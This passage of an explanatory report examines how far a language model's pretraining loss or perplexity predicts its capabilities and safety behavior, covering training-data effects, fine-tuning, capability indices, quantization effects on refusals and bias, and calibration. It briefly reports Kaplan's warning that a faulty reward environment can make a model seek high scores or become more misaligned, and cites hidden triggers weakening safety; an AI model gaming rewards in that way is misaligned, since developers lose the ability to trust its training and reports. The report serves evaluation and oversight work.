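Both studies held the training data fixed, but *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared 31 public models from many developers, whose data, tokenizers and designs all differed. The correlation between average benchmark score and bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The correlation is high in large part because the models ranged widely in ability, so it is not good evidence that differences in training data hardly matter. The two figures imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. If each model's score misses the line by about 3.1 points, the scores of two models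 that compress text equally well will typically differ by 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points, so the line can separate a weak model from a strong one but not two close competitors.

The study also excluded three of Alibaba's Qwen models from its line for mathematics, because a membership test suggested that their training data included benchmark questions. All three scored above the line. DeepSeek's coding models were consistently above the line for coding, and the researchers suspected a similar cause but couldn't confirm it. Excluding the Qwen models was reasonable, but an evaluator looking at one new model may not know whether it belongs on the line.

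### Models with different training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the training setup at a time and looked at more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Within one setup, the two losses followed a curve of this form:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

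The two $E$ terms are estimates of the lowest losses the setup could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the standard transformer architecture with Mamba, a very different one, usually moved it only slightly. Changing the training data moved it a lot.

Two of their models show how large the effect can be. Both use the Llama design, have 417 million parameters, and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages chosen for their educational value, and the other on C4, which is more general web text.

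| Loss on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| General text (average of five sets) | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in a scene) | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average of the five tests | 4.04 | 4.78 |

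The two models have the same average loss, but they learned different things because they were trained on different data. The FineWeb-Edu model is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions, which account for more than four fifths of the gap in the averages, while the C4 model is slightly better on everyday situations. An evaluator who saw only the first row would miss these differences and call the models equally capable.

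In the same experiment, two models trained on the same data had similar but not equal test losses. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an average test loss of 3.88, compared with 4.04 for a Llama model of about the same size, even though the Mamba model's loss on general text was slightly higher, at 3.63. This difference is much smaller than the one between the two datasets. These figures are all losses, and a lower loss on the right answers doesn't always lead to more right answers. For example, one Mamba model followed its fitted curve on ARC-Challenge but never beat random guessing.

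Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, had already found larger differences in what models could do. They trained Korean models with 1.3 billion parameters on different sources and measured their perplexity with the same vocabulary and test text. The model trained on blogs had a perplexity of 152, and one trained on online communities and news had 154. On a reading-comprehension test with a few solved examples in the prompt, the blog model scored 69 out of 100 and the other scored 23. In another pair, the model with the higher perplexity did better. A model trained only on online communities had a perplexity of 171 and scored 14, while one trained on a mix of news, books and speech had a perplexity of 226 and scored 49.

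Mixing sources could also produce an ability that neither source produced alone. A model trained on a question-and-answer site scored 19, one trained on encyclopedias scored 12, and one trained on both scored 61. Shin and colleagues suggest that the variety of text led the model to learn how to pick up a task from its prompt. The differences between their models were much smaller after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

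Xia and colleagues correctly object that this study covered only four tasks and a few models. The reading test also used only one random choice of examples, but a gap of 46 points at nearly equal perplexity is hard to attribute to noise. The two studies are compatible. Shin and colleagues found that perplexity and scores moved together within a single training run, and Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship may be less clear across models with different training data.

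Most recently, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers can compare model designs by loss alone, as long as the training data stays the same. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and say explicitly that changing the data breaks it. They take the idea mostly from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but they also checked it on several easy tasks with two transformer designs of up to 134 million parameters, and the results for both fell on one curve.

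This seriously limits the charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Each company chooses its own data and keeps it private, so equal losses would not show that their models are equally capable. The same problem arises within one company if it changes its data from one generation to the next. Adding text that resembles the test corpus will lower the loss, even without contamination, and the gain in other abilities may be smaller than the curve suggests.

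### Forecasting a score from the loss

Developers would like to train small models, measure their loss and scores, and predict how a large model will do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by going back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. In the best case, the score $y$ follows a simple function of the loss $L$:

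$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Researchers fit the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ on small models, then insert the loss they expect from a larger model to predict its score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Lower loss can still help on the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure. Scores on a task with a late, steep rise improve as loss falls, but nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve. Some failures also come from how the experiment was set up. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but showed one in another set with a wider range of losses. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean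 curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

The choice of held-out text can also reverse a comparison between models with different training data. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 did better at the same loss.

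The 2025 and 2026 papers make different claims, which can both be true. Two models with the same training data and the same loss can have the same score on a task even if nobody could have predicted that score from weaker models. Concluding from loss that a new model matches an old one is therefore safer than forecasting what a better model will do.

### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden gain

A model learns to predict some tokens earlier than others. Xia and colleagues followed the perplexity of individual tokens during training. Many tokens, mostly function words and punctuation, stopped improving early. Others got worse for a while, and in the larger models some of these later improved again. Average perplexity fell smoothly throughout, so a skill that affects few tokens can develop quickly without a visible bend in the loss curve.

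A test's scoring method can also create a jump. Du and colleagues point out that the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss on that answer, not on the average loss over the corpus. Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long, and the model samples each token from its own probabilities. It gets the answer right only if all 20 tokens are right.

| Loss per token of the answer (nats) | Typical probability of each token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
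|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first two models would probably score zero, although the second is much better than the first. The last two improvements in loss are smaller than the first, yet they account for nearly all of the rise in the score.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, because the right option has to become more probable than the wrong ones. Xia and colleagues found that, for most of training, both the right and the wrong options became more probable. Accuracy rose when their probabilities began to diverge. A falling loss on the right answers therefore doesn't raise the score if the wrong answers become more probable just as fast.

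In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that pass-or-fail scoring explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models. Du and colleagues tested this on the two exams by replacing accuracy with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of the right choice. The improvement still began at a particular loss, so pass-or-fail scoring can explain some sudden gains but probably not all. The gains may also be less sudden than they seem. Past the threshold, the scores in Du and colleagues' study rose gradually, and Xia and colleagues saw smooth growth during training on tasks where performance seemed to jump when they compared only finished models. A bend in the curve can easily look like a jump when there are only a handful of model sizes, each several times larger than the last.

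### Fine-tuning can reverse the order

Several studies have found base models that predict text better and then do worse after fine-tuning.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving until training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did 2–3% worse on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and only about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

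To find out why, they trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, had a similar effect. At first, longer pretraining improves the model more than this growing fragility harms it, but eventually the harm is larger. Fine-tuning with smaller adjustments does less damage, but it also limits what the model can learn.

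It is uncertain how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version, which also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the small model. If the effect depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, the larger model would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach the point where the effect appeared in the small one.

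The choice of pretraining settings can also change how two models rank after fine-tuning. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay makes a model gain more from fine-tuning, so a base model that is worse after pretraining can end up better. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 variants of a model with a billion parameters to test whether measures taken from the pretrained models could predict which of any two would do better after fine-tuning. Perplexity was misleading, but other measures cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half.

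In principle, two models can make identical predictions and still perform differently after further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate its entropy, which is the lowest average loss a model can reach. They trained models until their loss was almost that low, at which point all the models must give nearly the same probabilities. When the researchers then trained these models on other tasks, larger models did better than smaller ones, and models that had kept pre-training after their loss stopped falling continued to improve. The researchers could also deliberately pre-train a model in a way that hurt its later performance without raising its loss.

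Liu and colleagues found that the models that did best were those whose loss changed least when their parameters shifted slightly. Springer and colleagues found that longer training made models more sensitive to such shifts, so the two studies conflict on whether more training helps. The difference may come from the setup, since Liu and colleagues used simplified text and most of their models filled in blanks instead of predicting the next token. The loss of real models is probably not close enough to the entropy of real text for this exact situation to arise. In both studies, though, the loss did not indicate how a model would respond to further training.

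### There is no human level on the loss scale

Human ability isn't a useful reference point on a loss chart, because even small models beat people at predicting the next token. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages of web text and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after every guess. The participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, also beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

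Some of the gap arose because tokens often aren't whole words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, the gap shrank considerably.

A second experiment estimated human perplexity, because guessing the most likely token isn't the same as assigning probabilities. Nobody can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that people would have given to the real token. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate is rough because it covers only 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. But the method tends to underestimate perplexity, which favors the participants.

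Earlier claims that people have a perplexity of about 12 are unreliable. Shlegeris and colleagues traced that figure to a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. Its researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond the data.

Loss does not track ability across people and language models as it does among language models, since the participants had a higher loss than GPT-Neo-125M but are more capable. Predicting web text rewards knowledge of how often names, phrases and spellings occur, and models have seen vastly more text than any person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that the models' advantage may partly reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that they could still be poor at planning. A developer who wants to limit how far AI exceeds human ability has to measure human ability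 on tasks, because no value of the loss corresponds to it.

### When the inference is sound

The case for using loss is strongest when the base models being compared have the same training data and are scored on the same clean text. If a new model's loss equals an older model's, its abilities are probably about the same, including those nobody has tested. This could be useful for safety, because an evaluator who has tested the older model thoroughly has some reason to expect similar results from the new one. The case is weaker if either loss is close to the entropy of the text or the developer plans to fine-tune the models.

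A model with a lower loss on the same data is probably better on average, but the lower loss is weaker evidence about any particular ability. To infer an ability from loss, the evaluator needs to know that scores on the relevant task have followed the loss, and that the new loss is within the range already tested. A small drop in loss doesn't rule out a new dangerous ability. Even if a new model's loss is only 0.02 nats lower, the older model may have been just short of a threshold, or the improvement may be concentrated in the tokens that matter for that ability. The developer therefore has to test for the ability directly.

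When two developers train on different data, an evaluator can check whether comparing their models' losses is fair before relying on the comparison. Lourie and colleagues recommend a check of this kind in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They plot accuracy against loss on several tasks that are easy enough for small models to beat random guessing. If checkpoints from both developers fall on one curve, their losses are comparable for those tasks and probably for similar ones. If one developer's models lie consistently above the other's, equal loss doesn't mean equal ability, and the distance between the curves shows how much they differ. This check takes far less compute than training a model, but it requires access to several checkpoints from each developer. The evaluator is also relying on task scores to justify using the loss.

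An evaluator of a finished product has to test the model after all its training, because the pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

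## Behavior that changes while the loss stays the same

An evaluator who wants the loss to reflect post-training can score the finished model instead of its base model. But the loss can still stay almost constant while the behavior changes, because it is an average over many tokens.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an update lowers the probability a model gives to a token from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on that token rises from 0.105 to 2.303 nats. If this happens to one token in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by 0.00022 nats, which is less than four days of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss fell until early 2026. But if the token is the first word of a refusal, a model that samples from these probabilities goes from starting a refusal nine times in ten to once in ten.

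The usual way of computing a loss makes such a change harder to see. When a model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes context for the next, so "Sure" tends to lead to an answer and "Sorry" to a refusal. When an evaluator scores a fixed text, the model predicts each token from the actual text before it, whatever the model would have written itself. Suppose a test text consists only of refusals, each 200 tokens long, and the model changes so that it would refuse only a tenth of the time. The loss rises only on the first token of each refusal, because given that token, the model can predict the rest as well as before. The average loss therefore rises by just 0.011 nats per token. The rise would be far smaller on ordinary web text and code, which contain hardly any refusals.

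Changes in a model's predictions can also cancel out in the loss. Say two positions in a text each have two plausible tokens. Model A gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The models have the same total loss but disagree strongly at both positions. An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can measure this disagreement by computing the KL divergence between their predictions at each position. In this example, it is 1.76 nats at both. Averaging the divergences can hide large disagreements at a few positions, so it makes sense to look at the largest values too.

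### The capability index

Both Kaplan and Ivanov compare loss with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI publishes. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them:

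$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A much weaker model scores near zero, or near chance on a multiple-choice test, and a much stronger one scores near 100%. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from existing results for about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests.

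The index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about 12 points below GPT-5, and Ho and colleagues equate that gap with an average year of progress among the leading models. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, since developers can train for particular tests and scores depend on how the tester runs the model. A 10-point gain may also not represent the same increase in ability at 100 as at 150, because the spacing depends on the assumed curve.

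Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, agrees closely with the public one for older models, but Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI and 162.5 on Epoch AI's index (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal settings, which may explain part of the gap.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan's main evidence that loss doesn't capture something important is a set of models with nearly equal losses but very different AECI scores. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, gives the figures, and Epoch AI's public scores provide a check on them.

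| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

"Claude 3.6" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the losses are comparable only within each company.

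From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss falls by only 0.002. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which is more than a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, yet GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower. Noise in the benchmarks can't explain that 12-point gap, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals don't overlap (134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3). The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is less certain, because the interval for 3.6, 129.9 to 138.7, includes the older model's score.

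The figures suggest that GPT-4o and o1 share a base model. If they do, the chart shows the same measurement twice, which would explain the equal losses. The same may be true of the three Claude models. The difference in capability would then have to come from what happened after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to write out long reasoning before answering, so they also use more computation on each question. The 22-point difference therefore reflects both better training and more computation per question, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

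GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer pair for judging the loss, since neither is a reasoning model. There the lower loss does go with a higher score, by 10 points. Loss also tracks the index closely across recent Claude models. The article lists both figures for seven from 2026, of which three are internal:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
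| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.95. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic was improving pretraining and post-training at the same time, and either could have raised the scores. The August model also scores lower than Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss.

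The number of index points gained per nat of loss reduction also varies. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the index rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and an AECI of 176.4, the loss fell by 0.141 nats and the index rose by 27 points, little more than half as many points per nat. 机器之心 reports a finding by Cotra and Denain that the fall in OpenAI's loss accelerated sharply in 2026 without an equally large acceleration in ECI. One possible reason is that OpenAI measures its loss on code and may have trained its newer models on more of it.

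Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. This fits the OpenAI models if the lower bound means what a developer can get from a base model with ordinary post-training. More reinforcement learning can make the same base model much more capable. The lower bound isn't strict, because poor post-training can leave a model below it.

The index measures capability, so these pairs alone don't show that refusals or honesty changed. Reinforcement learning can also affect those. It uses "environments", which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards, and Anthropic runs thousands of them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward in even one environment can make a model more misaligned or more inclined to seek high scores, and he links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments. Such a fault would not change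 the pretraining loss.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs are a handful of cases that he chose to make a point. Ivanov estimated the average effect across all open-weight reasoning models for which both an ECI score and the base model were available, leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. The remaining 19 models date from January 2025 to July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He computed each base model's loss on text published after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted a linear model:

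$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the base model, $t$ is the release date of the finished model in years, and $c$ is the yearly gain in ECI among models with the same loss. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variance in scores ($R^2 = 0.90$). The estimate of $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would have continued with no improvement in loss. This also limits how much a cap on loss could slow progress.

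The release date stands in for everything that improved over time and doesn't show up in the loss. This includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when the model is used, training on the outputs of stronger models, and training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, so the 52% is not an estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

Nineteen models is also a small sample for separating two causes that moved together, since newer models tend to have lower losses. Models from the same developer share methods and sometimes a base model, so the 19 are not independent observations, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. Ivanov found that restricting the data to one developer could move the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars of every variant he tried.

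Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. Some evidence suggests that the fixed-loss gain can be much faster for a while. Scores rose 22 points in the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, which is more than three times Ivanov's rate. Reasoning models were introduced during that period, whereas every model in his sample was already a reasoning model. Epoch AI's trend lines show the same break. Since September 2024 the leading scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

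### Smaller copies of the same model

People often compress a model, meaning they shrink the model itself, to save memory. The most common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) was an early warning against judging compressed models by perplexity alone. It tested them for harmful output, biased treatment of social groups and bias against dialects. Compression sometimes reduced harmful output while making the treatment of groups worse, and stronger compression didn't affect all groups equally. An average safety score can therefore hide a change, much as a loss can.

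*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) put numbers on the mismatch. Its researchers compared the change in perplexity with the share of previously unbiased test items on which the compressed model gave a stereotyped answer:

| Compressed models | Rise in perplexity | Items newly biased |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, all models | under 0.2% | 0.1–0.9% |
| 4-bit, all models | 2.8–10.5% | 2.2–5.6% |
| 3-bit, Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 17.7% |

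At 8 bits both measures change little, so perplexity isn't misleading there. In the last row perplexity rises by 10.2%, or 0.097 nats, which would be a large gap between two base models. The last two rows include two models that perplexity could not have distinguished, even though their bias changed by very different amounts. One of the 4-bit models had a slightly larger rise in perplexity than Mistral-7B did at 3 bits, yet at most 5.6% of its items became biased, less than a third of Mistral's share.

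The shares count only items that got worse, so the net increase in bias is smaller if other items improved. The change was also concentrated in a subset of items that the researchers classed as having latent bias. The average difference between the 3-bit and full-precision models was 0.742 on that subset and 0.179 over all items, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Selecting items that are prone to bias tends to enlarge the effect, but they are also the items that someone worried about bias would examine.

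Another place to save memory is the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already read. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), storing these results in fewer bits destroyed the safety behavior of most of the 11 models tested while their perplexity on Wikipedia text was still close to normal. These are the perplexities of five of them:

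| Model | 16-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.37 | 7.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73 | 7.75 | 7.85 | 11.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.43 | 6.46 | 7.18 | 30.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54 | 5.58 | 6.60 | 27.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.52 | 1,803 | 44,985 | 69,767 |

How strongly this counts against perplexity depends on the number of bits. At 6 bits, ten of the 11 models are within 1% of their normal perplexity, and hardly anyone would be alarmed. At 4 bits, the perplexity of those ten is between 1.6% and 19% above normal, so a strict threshold would flag them all. The exception at 6 bits is Qwen-2.5-7B, whose perplexity rises so much that an evaluator would know at once that the model was broken.

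Refusal rates can also change a great deal, depending on the quantization method. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which the refusal rates of some compressed copies changed by up to 57 percentage points. These copies used AWQ, GPTQ, or the GGUF file format at 2 to 3 bits. No copy made with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit setting for GGUF files, changed by more than 3 points. A test of one compressed copy is therefore poor evidence about another copy of the same model.

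*QuantiBias* (2026) proposes a reason why changes in bias in particular might not show up in perplexity. Many quantization methods run the model on a sample of text, usually called calibration data, to decide which parameters need the most precision. If nothing in the sample involves bias, the parameters that limit bias may get too little precision. On this account, the method tries to preserve something close to low perplexity on text like the sample, so low perplexity there is weak evidence about anything the sample left out. *QuantiBias* also found that letting a model reason before answering halved the bias in open-ended answers for Qwen but made no difference for Gemma.

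Some apparent changes are noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* notes that in earlier studies, safety verdicts flipped between runs of the same model with different random seeds. A fair test has to compare the compressed copy with a second run of the original, or with a copy whose parameters contain random errors as large as those from compression. Small enough random errors seem to leave average safety intact.

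*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that hidden triggers and fine-tuning on a narrow task, even a harmless one, can also weaken a model's safety behavior. Average log-likelihood on ordinary text may not reveal either problem.

### When the loss rises and behavior improves

A developer can also improve a model's behavior in a way that raises its loss on web text. Suppose that 30% of the replies to beginners' questions on some forum open with an insult and 70% with help. A base model that has learned these frequencies exactly gives the two openings probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and its average loss at that point is the entropy, 0.611 nats. Post-training then lowers the probability of an insult to 0.01. This makes the model clearly better as an assistant, but its average loss at the same point in the forum text more than doubles, to 1.389 nats, because 30% of the real replies still open with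 an insult.

The example follows from the formula that splits the loss into entropy and KL divergence. If a base model's predictions matched the text perfectly, any change to them would raise the loss. Real base models fall short of that, so post-training could in principle lower the loss on some text. But pretraining has optimized the parameters heavily for low loss, and training for a different goal will usually undo some of that optimization, as fine-tuning did in Springer and colleagues' small models. A developer can limit the rise in loss by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into post-training.

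If the loss is higher after post-training, the model may therefore have stopped imitating things its developer doesn't want, forgotten something useful, or become overconfident, which is a calibration problem. Sorting the tokens by how much their loss rose helps to tell these apart. If the largest increases are on insults and forum chatter, there is little to worry about, but if they are on chemical formulas or the arguments of a Python function, the model has probably lost knowledge.

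### Which versions one can compare

The losses of two base models with similar training data are a good guide to the finished products only if the post-training was similar too. When it differs, the more recent model may well be stronger at the same loss. Ivanov's estimate suggests adding about 7 ECI points for each year between the releases, and considerably more if only one is a reasoning model. Loss is little help in comparing two products built on the same base model, even if an evaluator measures it on the finished models, because the result depends partly on how far each has moved from the style of the test text.

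A jump in loss like Qwen's is enough to reject a compressed copy without further tests. If the loss hasn't changed, the copy probably still predicts general text about as well as the original, but its refusals and biases need to be tested separately. The same applies to any update that the developer describes as minor.

Such a test should compare the two versions prompt by prompt, because changes can cancel out in the totals here too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* cites a study of quantized models in which accuracy fell by less than 2% while 5–16% of the answers changed, because new correct answers offset many of the new errors. Suppose an evaluator gives the original model 1,000 harmful requests twice, and its decision to refuse changes on 20 of them. If the compressed copy differs from the original on 25, that is about what chance would produce. If it differs on 80, and in 70 of those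 the original refused and the copy complied, the copy is less safe, regardless of its perplexity.

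## Checking calibration

Post-training can raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, which is a failure of calibration. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often its predictions come true. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Loss depends on both calibration and how well the model distinguishes between cases, so a model can have a lower loss than another but be worse calibrated.

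### Why log loss rewards the right probabilities

Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ of happening and a model gives it a probability of $q$. The model's expected loss is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Like the loss on a text, this expected loss is an entropy plus a KL divergence, so only $q = p$ minimizes it. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 70%, a model that gives 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9.

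Some scores that look reasonable aren't highest on average when a model reports the true probability. Suppose a model that gives an event probability $q$ earns $q$ points if the event happens and $1-q$ points if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the model earns 0.58 points on average by giving 0.7 and 0.70 by giving 1, so the score rewards exaggeration.

Log loss therefore gives a model no reason to misreport its probabilities, but this doesn't mean that the better calibrated of two models has the lower loss. To see why, sort a model's predictions into groups that share the same probability $q_k$. Let $w_k$ be the share of predictions in group $k$ and $o_k$ the frequency with which they came true. The average loss splits into two parts:

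$$L=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(o_k\,\|\,q_k)}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,H(o_k)}_{\text{separation}}$$

$H(o)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $o$. The calibration part is zero when every predicted probability matches how often the event happens in the cases given that prediction. The separation part is small when the model sorts cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens.

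Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who gives 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless, and her log loss is 0.611. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this example to show that calibration is only a minimal requirement. Another forecaster gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her loss is 0.325. If she exaggerated these forecasts to 99% and 1%, her loss would rise to 0.470, still well below the first forecaster's.

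### Three models on yes-or-no questions

The same thing can happen with language models. Here are three that answer yes-or-no questions, each with the same confidence every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Calibration part | Separation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B | 85% | 0.95 | 0.493 | 0.070 | 0.423 |
| C | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 0.277 | 0.423 |

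Model B is overconfident, since it is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies. It still has a lower loss than model A because its better accuracy slightly outweighs its poor calibration. Model C is as accurate as B, but its loss is much higher than A's, and even higher than the 0.693 that a model would get by always giving both answers 50%.

If B and C gave each of their answers a probability of 0.85, both would have a loss of 0.423, and their answers would not change. Kalai and Vempala note that simple corrections of this kind can both calibrate any predictor and lower its log loss. An evaluator should fit such a correction on one set of questions and test it on another.

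### When perplexity favors the less accurate model

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how much accuracy a model has to gain to make up for an increase in confidence. They assume, as in the table, that a model has the same confidence $c$ in every answer. If its accuracy is $a$, its loss is

$$L=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

At a new confidence $c'$, the loss stays the same if the accuracy becomes

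$$a'=\frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

Plotting $a'$ against confidence gives an equal-perplexity curve. To match model A's perplexity, a model with a confidence of 0.95 needs an accuracy of 84.7%, which model B just exceeds. At a confidence of 0.99 it needs 89.3%, and model C falls short of that.

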